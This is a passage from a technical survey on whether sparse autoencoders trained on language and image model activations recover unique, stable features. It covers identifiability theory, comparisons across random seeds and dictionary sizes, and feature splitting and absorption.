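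The approximate RIP excludes such ambiguity for the sets of latents that occur in the data. For any two inputs, take all latents that are active on at least one of them. Every code that uses only these latents must have nearly the same length as the vector it produces. To measure how far a set S of latents is from this ideal, Nelson and colleagues use a quantity that, for directions of length one, equals

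R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i≠j} (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the directions of latents in S. R is zero if all directions are perpendicular. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.10.

The main theorem concerns two SAEs that both satisfy the approximate RIP and reconstruct every input with a small enough error. It also assumes that the active sets and the strengths are varied enough. The two dictionaries then agree up to order, sign and a small difference, and so do the codes. The differences shrink to zero along with the reconstruction error. The proof resembles the one by Hillar and Sommer:

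1. Take an active set of the first SAE. Among the inputs with this active set, enough varied ones also share an active set in the second SAE. Both SAEs reconstruct these inputs well, so the two sets of directions must span nearly the same subspace.
2. Take two active sets of the first SAE that have only one latent in common. The approximate RIP keeps their subspaces well apart except along the shared direction. The matching subspaces in the second SAE must therefore also share exactly one direction, and it must be nearly the same one.
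3. Repeating this for every latent matches the dictionaries, and the approximate RIP then ensures that the codes match too.

When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker, they found that one of their original assumptions was too weak for the first step. It guaranteed varied inputs for each active set of the first SAE, but those inputs could all have had different active sets in the second SAE. The corrected version assumes that the strengths fill a region of positive volume, so some group of inputs that share an active set in the second SAE is still varied.

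The theorem does not apply to current SAEs, because it requires a much smaller reconstruction error. With 40 active latents and activation vectors of length one, the squared error would have to be below about 0.00005 on every input, even under the best conditions. On Pythia-160M, the SAEs of Nelson and colleagues had average squared errors of about 0.15 to 0.18.

### Nearly perfect agreement on artificial data

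Nelson and colleagues use the theory to improve the standard TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK allows negative activations. iSAE, short for identifiable SAE, adds a penalty on R. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that repeats the step

z_new = AbsTopK(S z_old + W(x − b))

five times, starting from zero, where S is a learned matrix. The repeated steps let the encoder correct for the interference between latents that it has already activated.

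The researchers tested all four designs on noiseless data with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and 40 active features per input. The directions were either fully random or clustered so that some were similar. The table compares separate runs of the same design. "Code overlap" is the overlap of the active sets after matching, and "code difference" is the distance between matched codes, divided by their average length. For the second-to-last column, the researchers discarded the encoders and computed new codes from each dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP).

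| Directions | Design | Squared error | R | Code overlap | Code difference | Code overlap with OMP | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.882 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| Random | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 0.557 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| Random | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.487 | 0.558 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Random | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
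| Clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.149 | 0.840 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
| Clustered | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.393 | 0.637 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| Clustered | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.497 | 0.526 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| Clustered | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.873 | 0.219 | 0.877 | 0.932 |

With random directions, the AbsTopK results isolate the effect of the encoder. The dictionaries from separate runs are very similar, and OMP finds mostly the same active latents with either one. The one-step encoders agree on far fewer active latents, but repeating the encoding step removes almost all of this disagreement. The penalty on R makes no difference with random directions, because they already have a low R, but it helps somewhat when directions are clustered.

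The table measures agreement between runs, not similarity to the true directions. But iSAE-ME reconstructs exactly sparse data almost perfectly, so it is unlikely to have learned a wrong dictionary.

The TopK results differ from those of Korznikov and colleagues, who found that TopK recovered 99.9% of equally common features. The main reason is probably the sign of the strengths. Korznikov and colleagues used only positive strengths, so one latent per feature was enough. Nelson and colleagues drew strengths from a Gaussian distribution and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, about half of which are negative. A TopK latent cannot be negative, so TopK would need two latents per feature, one for each sign, or 8,192 in total, but the SAE had only 4,096.

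The measurements fit this explanation. An SAE that covers half of the 8,192 signed directions should miss about half of the squared length of a typical vector, and TopK missed 0.447 of it. If each run covered a random half, 62.5% of the latents in one run could be paired with identical latents in the other, ignoring signs. The average similarity would then be slightly above 0.625, close to the observed 0.606. Allowing negative activations raised the similarity to 0.935 without any extra latents.

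### Less agreement on real activations

On real activations, the same improvements had mixed effects. Nelson and colleagues trained the four designs on activation vectors from Pythia-160M and DINOv2, an image model from Meta, again with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active.

| Model | Design | Squared error | R | Code overlap | Code difference | Code overlap with OMP | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
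| Pythia-160M (text) | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M (text) | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M (text) | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M (text) | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
| DINOv2 (images) | TopK | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2 (images) | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.424 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
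| DINOv2 (images) | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.372 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 (images) | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.137 | 0.356 | 0.451 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

Negative activations made the Pythia codes much more stable but reconstruction slightly worse. In DINOv2, they hardly changed the code overlap. Without the penalty, R was well above 0.10 in both models, so latents that are active together overlap more than random directions would. The penalty brought R much closer to 0.10, as intended, and OMP found more similar codes. The codes from the SAE's own encoder became more stable in DINOv2 but less stable in Pythia.

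iSAE-ME, almost perfectly stable on random artificial directions, had the best reconstruction in both models and the lowest code overlap. On Pythia, it was less stable than plain TopK in both its active sets and its dictionary. Its code difference was smaller than that of TopK, however, so its runs may disagree mainly about weakly active latents. On DINOv2, it did worse than TopK on every measure of agreement in the table.

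Since the multi-step encoder did improve reconstruction, Nelson and colleagues suspect that the main remaining obstacle is training rather than what the encoder can express. They also note that 4,096 latents may be too few. A third possibility is that real activation vectors are not sums of 40 directions from any fixed list of this size. Many dictionaries might then fit about equally well, and a better encoder would not make any one of them fit clearly better than the rest.

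Standard benchmarks may not detect this instability. On Pythia, the four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a sparse probing test, but their code overlap ranged from 0.375 to 0.631.

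## Do independently trained autoencoders find the same features?

Two SAEs that start from different random weights and train on the same activation vectors usually learn many of the same latents, but not all of them. Most estimates of the shared fraction range from about 30% to 75%, though some settings give far less. The shared latents account for most of the reconstruction. Many of the others may be different ways of dividing up the same part of activation space.

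### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, and only 42% of latents met these criteria.

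When an SAE was compared with one other run, 58% of its latents had no match, and about 35% still had none when it was compared with eight. This share seemed to level off well above zero as more runs were added, so each new run would probably add latents that no earlier run had found.

Many of these unmatched latents, or "orphans", have clear meanings. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test. The orphan's assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and fires on single characters inside longer words. On average, though, shared latents had better labels than orphans.

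The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was lowest in the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, where SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them.

They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model really uses. This matters because some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and then check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. A single SAE can't provide such a list if SAEs trained with new seeds keep learning interpretable latents that it lacks.

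### An average of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 42%

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They match decoder directions one to one and measure the average absolute cosine similarity, which is 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. They argue that researchers should routinely report this measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If latents recur, researchers can reuse labels across SAEs, and others can replicate the circuits built from those latents. Song and colleagues accept latents from a single run for exploration, but not for claims about causes or safety.

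An average of 0.80 and a shared fraction of 42% can describe the same two dictionaries. Suppose each has 100 latents, and the matched pairs fall into three groups with these made-up similarities:

| Number of pairs | Decoder similarity | Encoder similarity | Shared under the test of Paulo and Belrose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | No |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0.30 | No |

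The average decoder similarity is (42 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.80 + 18 × 0.45)/100 = 0.80, but only 42% of the latents are shared. The 40 pairs in the middle row raise the average but fail the test because of their encoders. The average similarity and the shared fraction can also differ because of the decoders alone. If 40 pairs have a similarity of 0.98 and 60 have 0.68, the average is again 0.80, but only 40% pass a threshold of 0.7.

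The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, similarity averaged 0.72 among latents with the same partner in both matchings and 0.33 among the rest, so the overall average must be below 0.72. Song and colleagues used half as many latents on Pythia, which tends to increase overlap. They also tried several sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest agreement.

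Latents with more similar directions tend to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model label both latents in a sample of matched pairs and rate the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58.

The studies also disagree about which SAE design is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found an average similarity of only 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia. Dead latents may be part of the reason, as Paulo and Belrose suggested in a later discussion, according to *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). Dead latents may stay near their random starting directions, where they are unlikely to match a latent in another run. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs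 did have more latents that rarely or never fired than their TopK SAEs.

### Which latents reappear?

It is hard to tell from only two or three runs how reliably any one latent recurs, so Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder.

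Latents varied widely around this average. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable latents by switching off random sets of each separately and measuring the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. They switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the unstable sets had more activity in total (4 × 0.18 = 0.72). Removing them still did far less damage, so an individual unstable latent matters little, and not only because it fires rarely.

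Stable and unstable latents also have different kinds of labels. Among latents with good labels, "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Div", while a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the labels alone.

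Rarity seems to play some part in whether a latent recurs. In the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues, average similarity rose from 0.51 for latents that fire on fewer than about 2 tokens in a million to 0.96 for those that fire on more than about 3% of tokens. But frequency predicts recurrence only weakly once the rarest latents are excluded. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which latents would recur, using only latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. They scored each predictor by how often it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. Frequency scored 0.61, while a combination of six simple statistics scored 0.87.

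A latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary was the best single predictor of its stability, at 0.82. Latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an SAE should have fewer alternatives to an isolated direction.

A latent in a crowded region could pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing activations token by token. The median correlation was 0.90 between a stable latent and its best match, and at most 0.03 between a stable latent and its second-best match. The matched latents therefore respond to the same tokens. Agreement was even closer in the most crowded regions.

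Stability also depended on how many latents could be active at once. On Pythia-70M, 64% of latents were stable across three runs when 64 could be active, 56% when 128 could, and only 3% when 256 could. Most latents were dead in the last case, but even among those that fired, only 16% were stable. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so 256 is the largest number of active latents for which the spark condition can hold. The drop in stability at this limit may be a coincidence, but one would expect ambiguity there.

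### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of several ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation for many unstable latents. They took the main directions of variation among the unstable latents in one SAE and measured how much of the unstable latents in another SAE these directions could reconstruct. The directions worked nearly as well on the second SAE as on the first. The unstable latents therefore span much the same subspace in each run, even though the individual latents differ.

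To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dictionary with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had random directions in the whole space, and the other 20 all lay in the same plane. They then trained several TopK SAEs on inputs that were each the sum of eight features at strength 1.

As with the three directions in the earlier example, the features in the plane are ambiguous because one vector can have several sparse codes. An SAE can reconstruct the plane well with many different sets of directions, and which set it learns can depend on the random seed. The spark of this dictionary is at most 3, far below what unique codes with eight active features require.

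The SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the subspaces they spanned in different runs were more alike than expected by chance.

That rate is too low to be explained by ambiguity within the plane alone. At a threshold of 0.7, two directions match if they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so if a run had 20 latents spread around the plane, almost any direction in the plane would have a match. Many of the learned latents probably pointed partly out of the plane and mixed its features with others.

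The evidence from GPT-2 is also less clear than the evidence from artificial data. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents spread over about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Two random 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would overlap a good deal anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that a shared subspace can produce instability, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable latent. Instability may also arise because some concepts are curves or surfaces, which many sets of directions can approximate equally well.

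The activation test by Lim and colleagues shows that stable latents are not arbitrary directions in a shared subspace. The test did not cover unstable latents, which could still be arbitrary.

### Does more training data help?

More training data makes SAEs agree more, but probably not enough to remove the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of latents that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's strict test.

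| Model and design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Reconstruction converged much sooner than the latents did. Ghosh and colleagues replaced Gemma's activation vectors with BatchTopK reconstructions and measured how much of its next-token performance the model kept, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5 million training tokens, the score was on average 0.007 below the reference, although only 2% of the latents matched. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference while its latents still have quite different directions.

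These figures compare a short run with a long one, so they don't measure how well two long runs agree. The runs also may not have been independent. In two of three examples of matched ReLU latents, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries (position 2782 in one example). With at least 16,384 positions, this is very unlikely to be chance, so these runs probably started from the same weights. Runs with different starting weights might agree less.

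Gerasimov and colleagues followed independent runs for much longer. The share of unstable latents fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The share of stable latents was still rising, but more and more slowly.

### Ways to make runs agree

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to build a more stable SAE out of several unstable ones. They pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored slightly better on sparse probing and interpretability, but slightly worse on two tests that change a model's behaviour by switching latents off. During the extra training, some latents drifted towards directions with lower reappearance rates, so the less stable directions must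 help somewhat with reconstruction. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one, although a modest number seems to be enough.

Penalising large weights is an option that needs less compute. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added the sum of squared weights to the training loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Because the decoder directions had a fixed length, the penalty affected only the encoder. The share of live latents that passed a strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died, leaving roughly 1,700 of 16,384 in the SAE they examined most closely. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by shrinking the dictionary, but they did not test this by training a small SAE without the penalty.

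Their match rate without the penalty was also unusually low. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7, while Lim and colleagues found 64% at the same layer of the same model. Even with the penalty, only about half of the live latents had such a match. Lim and colleagues used a dictionary half the size, but it's unclear whether this explains such a large difference. The penalty may be making up for some other weakness in the training setup.

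*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes requiring each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of actual activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In practice, the method averages a fixed set of cluster centres instead of the full data. The paper reports that this makes dictionaries much more stable.

Brzozowski and Chung found a flaw in that comparison. The archetypal SAEs all began with the same cluster centres as their dictionary, so any two runs agreed perfectly before training started, whereas the ordinary SAEs began with different random directions. To separate the effect of the shared start from that of the archetypal method, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same fixed start. The distances in the table are one minus the average similarity of matched directions, so lower values mean more agreement.

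| Design | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 (images) | Distance, Pythia-160M (text) | Explained variance, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK | Same cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With the same start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the data better. Brzozowski and Chung then gave both designs random starts on Pythia-160M. After 50 million tokens, the distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run averaged 0.17 for ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal ones. The constraint seems to slow convergence, at least in these small tests. They covered only one layer of one language model and one class of images.

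The researchers also point out that activation vectors often share a large average component. The cluster centres from Pythia-160M had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.36, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean. Without this subtraction, directions that stay near the mean look similar across runs regardless of what they represent.

Unlike a shared start, pooling uses latents that have recurred across runs with different initializations. But most of the evidence on stability still comes from runs that shared the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained their SAEs this way. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes their runs easier to match, but they have not tested the effect of changing the order.

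### What disagreement and agreement can prove

Disagreement between two runs doesn't show that the network has no true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The best 80 latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77. The comparison between runs includes the 80 surplus latents, which have no true feature to match. If the best 80 latents in each run have an average similarity of about 0.9 to each other, an average of 0.64 among the surplus latents would bring the overall figure to 0.77. The TopK SAEs of Nelson and colleagues also disagreed on artificial data with a fixed list of true features, most likely because their latents could not be negative.

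Disagreement between runs is still some evidence against a unique list of features. If a network had one clear set of features and SAEs were well suited to finding it, we would expect runs to agree more as SAEs get larger and train for longer. Longer training does increase agreement, up to a point. Larger dictionaries reduced agreement in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, though surplus latents or undertrained rare ones could also explain this. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a wider range of models and layers and found that larger dictionaries increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

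Agreement between runs doesn't prove that they found the true features either, because runs can also agree when they start from the same place, as with archetypal SAEs, or share a bias. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE with too few active latents can reduce its error by mixing correlated features. The training objective then favors the wrong directions in every run.

This bias matters because agreement tends to be highest when few latents are active. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share in GPT-2 fell from 62% with 32 active latents to 50% with 80. Song and colleagues got their highest agreement on Pythia with 20 active latents, the lowest number they tried. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of mixing below about 200 active latents in two other language models. Song and colleagues suggest using agreement between runs to choose the number of active latents,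 but they warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction can mean the number is too low.

Agreement between SAEs rules out some errors that automated labels miss. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The SAEs still got high interpretability scores, but few of their latents were stable. The stable latents in the trained model therefore depend on something the model learned, not just on the SAE design or the text. Their stability does not show that the model uses each of them as a separate unit. Lim and colleagues matched latents that fire on the same tokens, but did not test whether changing one has the same effect on the model's output as changing the other.

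## Do features survive when the dictionary grows or the data change?

Many features survive both changes, especially those that activate often. Broad features are especially likely to disappear when the dictionary grows. A small SAE may have one latent for dogs, while a larger one has separate latents for labradors, poodles and other breeds but none that fires on every dog. Two recent theories differ on whether the broad latent returns if the SAE keeps growing.

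### Labradors and other dogs

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, gives the example of base64, a way to write binary data as text. A smaller SAE had one latent for base64, while a larger one had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Feature absorption occurs within a single SAE, when a general latent fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because "short" has its own latent.

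A small calculation shows why sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose a network represents "dog" along (1, 0) and "labrador" along (0, 1), each with strength 1 when active. Every labrador is a dog, so a text about a labrador has the activation vector (1, 1), and a text about any other dog has (1, 0). The true dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The absorbed dictionary keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with (1, 1)/√2, the direction of the labrador vector. Either dictionary reconstructs both vectors perfectly.

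| Dictionary | Active latents, labrador | Active latents, other dog | Sum of activations, labrador | Sum of activations, other dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Absorbed | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

If a fifth of the texts about dogs are about labradors, the true dictionary uses an average of 1.2 active latents per dog text, and the absorbed dictionary uses 1. Training that rewards sparsity therefore favours the absorbed dictionary. But in that dictionary the latent along (1, 0) means "dog other than a labrador", so anyone who used it to detect dogs would miss every labrador.

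Partial absorption also lowers an L1 penalty. Suppose the labrador latent points along (δ, 1), scaled to length one, with δ between 0 and 1. On labradors, the dog latent then has an activation of 1 − δ and the labrador latent has √(1 + δ²). Their sum falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so every step towards absorption lowers the penalty. A penalty on only the number of active latents would not fall until absorption was complete, because both latents stay active until then.

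### Why a parent and child cannot both persist

Dorrell proves that under an L1 penalty, a parent feature such as "dog" and a child feature such as "labrador" can never both have their own latent in an optimal solution. An optimal solution here is a dictionary and a set of codes that minimise the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty, with non-negative activations and unit-length directions. The proof ignores the encoder.

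Take two latents, d and e, whose directions are at an angle θ. Divide the activation of e by its average over all inputs, and call the result u. The condition for an optimum is

min u ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ max u

where the minimum and maximum cover only the inputs on which d is off. In words, when one latent is off, the other must sometimes be weak enough and sometimes strong enough, and the exact limits depend on how similar their directions are. The same must hold with d and e swapped.

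The upper limit follows from a small change that leaves the reconstruction as it was:

1. On every input, lower the activation of d by a small fraction ε of the activation of e. To compensate, add ε times the direction of d to the direction of e.
2. The average activation of d falls by ε times the average of e. The new direction of e is longer by about ε cos θ, so scaling it back to length one raises the average activation of e by ε cos θ times its old value. The net saving is ε(1 − cos θ) times the average of e.
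3. If e is ever on while d is off, this change would make d negative. To prevent that, find the largest activation of e among the inputs on which d is off, and add ε times this number to d on every input. The SAE's offset can cancel the added constant.
4. The change lowers the penalty whenever the constant is smaller than the saving. At an optimum, the largest activation of e while d is off must therefore be at least 1 − cos θ times its average.

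Let d be the dog latent and e the labrador latent. The labrador latent is never on while the dog latent is off, so the constant in step 3 is zero. The change therefore always improves the objective unless cos θ = 1. The two latents can coexist only if they have the same direction, which would make them the same feature. This holds for dictionaries of any size.

Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. In the absorbed dictionary above, cos θ is 0.71, so 1 − cos θ is 0.29. While the "other dog" latent is off, the labrador latent ranges from zero to well above its average, which satisfies the condition. Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "any other dog".

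A similar condition applies when the child has no latent. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the best direction for the dog latent includes some of the labrador direction, even if the network represents the two at right angles. A broad latent in a small SAE can therefore fire on the right inputs without matching the network's direction for that feature.

Dorrell tested the condition on an existing SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small. None of about 14 million pairs of frequently active latents violated the condition on text like the training data, though some did on code and on French and German text. A single token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass, so the test rules out perfect hierarchies, but the SAE may still contain latents that are nearly parent and child.

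### One latent per ray

Under an L1 penalty, features would keep splitting for as long as the dictionary could grow. Suppose an SAE represents the vector (3, 4) as three units of (1, 0) and four units of (0, 1), with a total activation of 7. A latent that points at (3, 4) needs an activation of only 5. By the triangle inequality, a single latent aimed at the input always incurs a smaller penalty than several latents with different directions. With unlimited latents, the best solution therefore uses at most one per input.

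Inputs can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, meaning in exactly the same direction from the offset. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points that form a cross in two dimensions, and only four latents ended up active, one for each arm. A line has only two rays, so the theory predicts that a dense variable will get two latents with opposite directions.

Real activation vectors rarely lie on the same ray, so the limit is close to one latent per token of training data. For the 512 million tokens that Nelson and colleagues used, that could mean hundreds of millions of latents. So under this objective, splitting need not stop once every feature of the network has a latent.

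### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues instead start from the network, which they assume has a fixed list of M features. They assume that every activation vector is exactly Az, where z has at most K nonzero entries, all positive. They also assume the lower half of the restricted isometry property (RIP) for codes with up to 2K nonzero entries, so each vector has only one K-sparse code. They call the features atomic because, under these assumptions, no other dictionary is as economical.

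The theorem of Hillar and Sommer compares dictionaries with the same number of directions and the same limit on active features. Peng and colleagues also consider rivals with other sizes and limits. Suppose every combination of K features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths, and a rival dictionary that meets the same kind of RIP condition also reconstructs every vector exactly. Then:

- No rival of any finite size can represent every input with fewer than K active features.
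- A rival with M directions and at most K active features is the true dictionary, up to order.
- A rival with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active features on some input.

The three directions from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), illustrate the last point. Suppose only one feature is on at a time, so K = 1. A dictionary without the third direction can represent vectors along it only by using the other two together, which takes twice as many features.

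To prove this last point, Peng and colleagues link each true direction to the rival directions needed to represent it. Suppose the rival never needs 2K directions at once. Any group of up to 2K true directions is linearly independent, so it must be linked to at least as many rival directions. Any group of up to K true directions is linked to fewer than 2K rival directions, because the rival can represent all mixtures of the group with one small set. Together, these facts imply that a group of any size is linked to at least as many rival directions. By Hall's marriage theorem, each true direction can then be matched with a different rival direction, so the rival has at least M directions.

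The first point seems to conflict with Dorrell's limit, in which one active latent per input is enough, but the two concern different data. A finite sample lies on finitely many rays, so a large enough dictionary can have a latent for each. If two features vary continuously and independently, their vectors fill part of a plane, which contains infinitely many rays. No finite dictionary can then represent every vector exactly with one latent, although a very large one could come close.

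Real SAEs have fewer latents than the network may have features, and they reconstruct only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the density of feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of the densities of all features except the m most common. An SAE with m latents, the right limit K and an error within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every feature for which

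pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C depends on neither m nor M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers more and more features, starting with the most common.

The guarantee covers only a small part of the dictionary. If the density of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows with the square root of the number of latents. Ignoring the constant, the guarantee covers 64 features with 4,096 latents and about 360 with 131,072. SAEs did much better than this in simulations with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions and eight active at once. About 94 to 96% of the latents in each smaller SAE matched a latent with similar activations in every larger one.

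The recovery principle also assumes that every feature is sometimes on without any given other feature, which rules out hierarchies. A separate theorem covers families with one parent and two children. It shows that a large enough SAE has one latent for the parent and one for each child, each firing on nearly the same inputs as its feature. It does not establish the latents' directions, because the data still do not fully determine the children's directions.

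### Tests on two embedding models

If the theory is right, many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, and SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, so a search engine can compare texts by their vectors.

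The researchers trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million embeddings, in nine sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents. They allowed 32 active latents in the four smallest SAEs, 64 in the next three and 128 in the two largest. In the 4,096-latent SAE, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE, at the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. When the researchers matched latents by the correlation of their activations instead, the shares were 60% and 66%.

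Some latents would fail to match even if the dictionary stayed the same size, because changing the random seed also changes the result. The researchers measured both effects for Gemini.

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in another run of the same size | Number of larger SAEs | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 8 | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 5 | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 2 | 48% |

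At 32,768 latents, enlarging the dictionary leaves only slightly more latents unmatched than changing the seed does. The smallest SAE, by contrast, has the most stable latents between runs, but at least a third of all its latents have a match in the second run and lack one in at least one larger SAE. These latents are reproducible products of a small dictionary, which is another reason not to treat agreement between runs as proof that a feature is real.

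Common latents were more likely to survive, as the theory predicts. For SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, how often a latent fired predicted, with a score of 0.80 to 0.92 (0.5 is chance), whether it would have a match in every larger SAE. Lim and colleagues had found that frequency predicted agreement between seeds much less well, but they had excluded the rarest latents.

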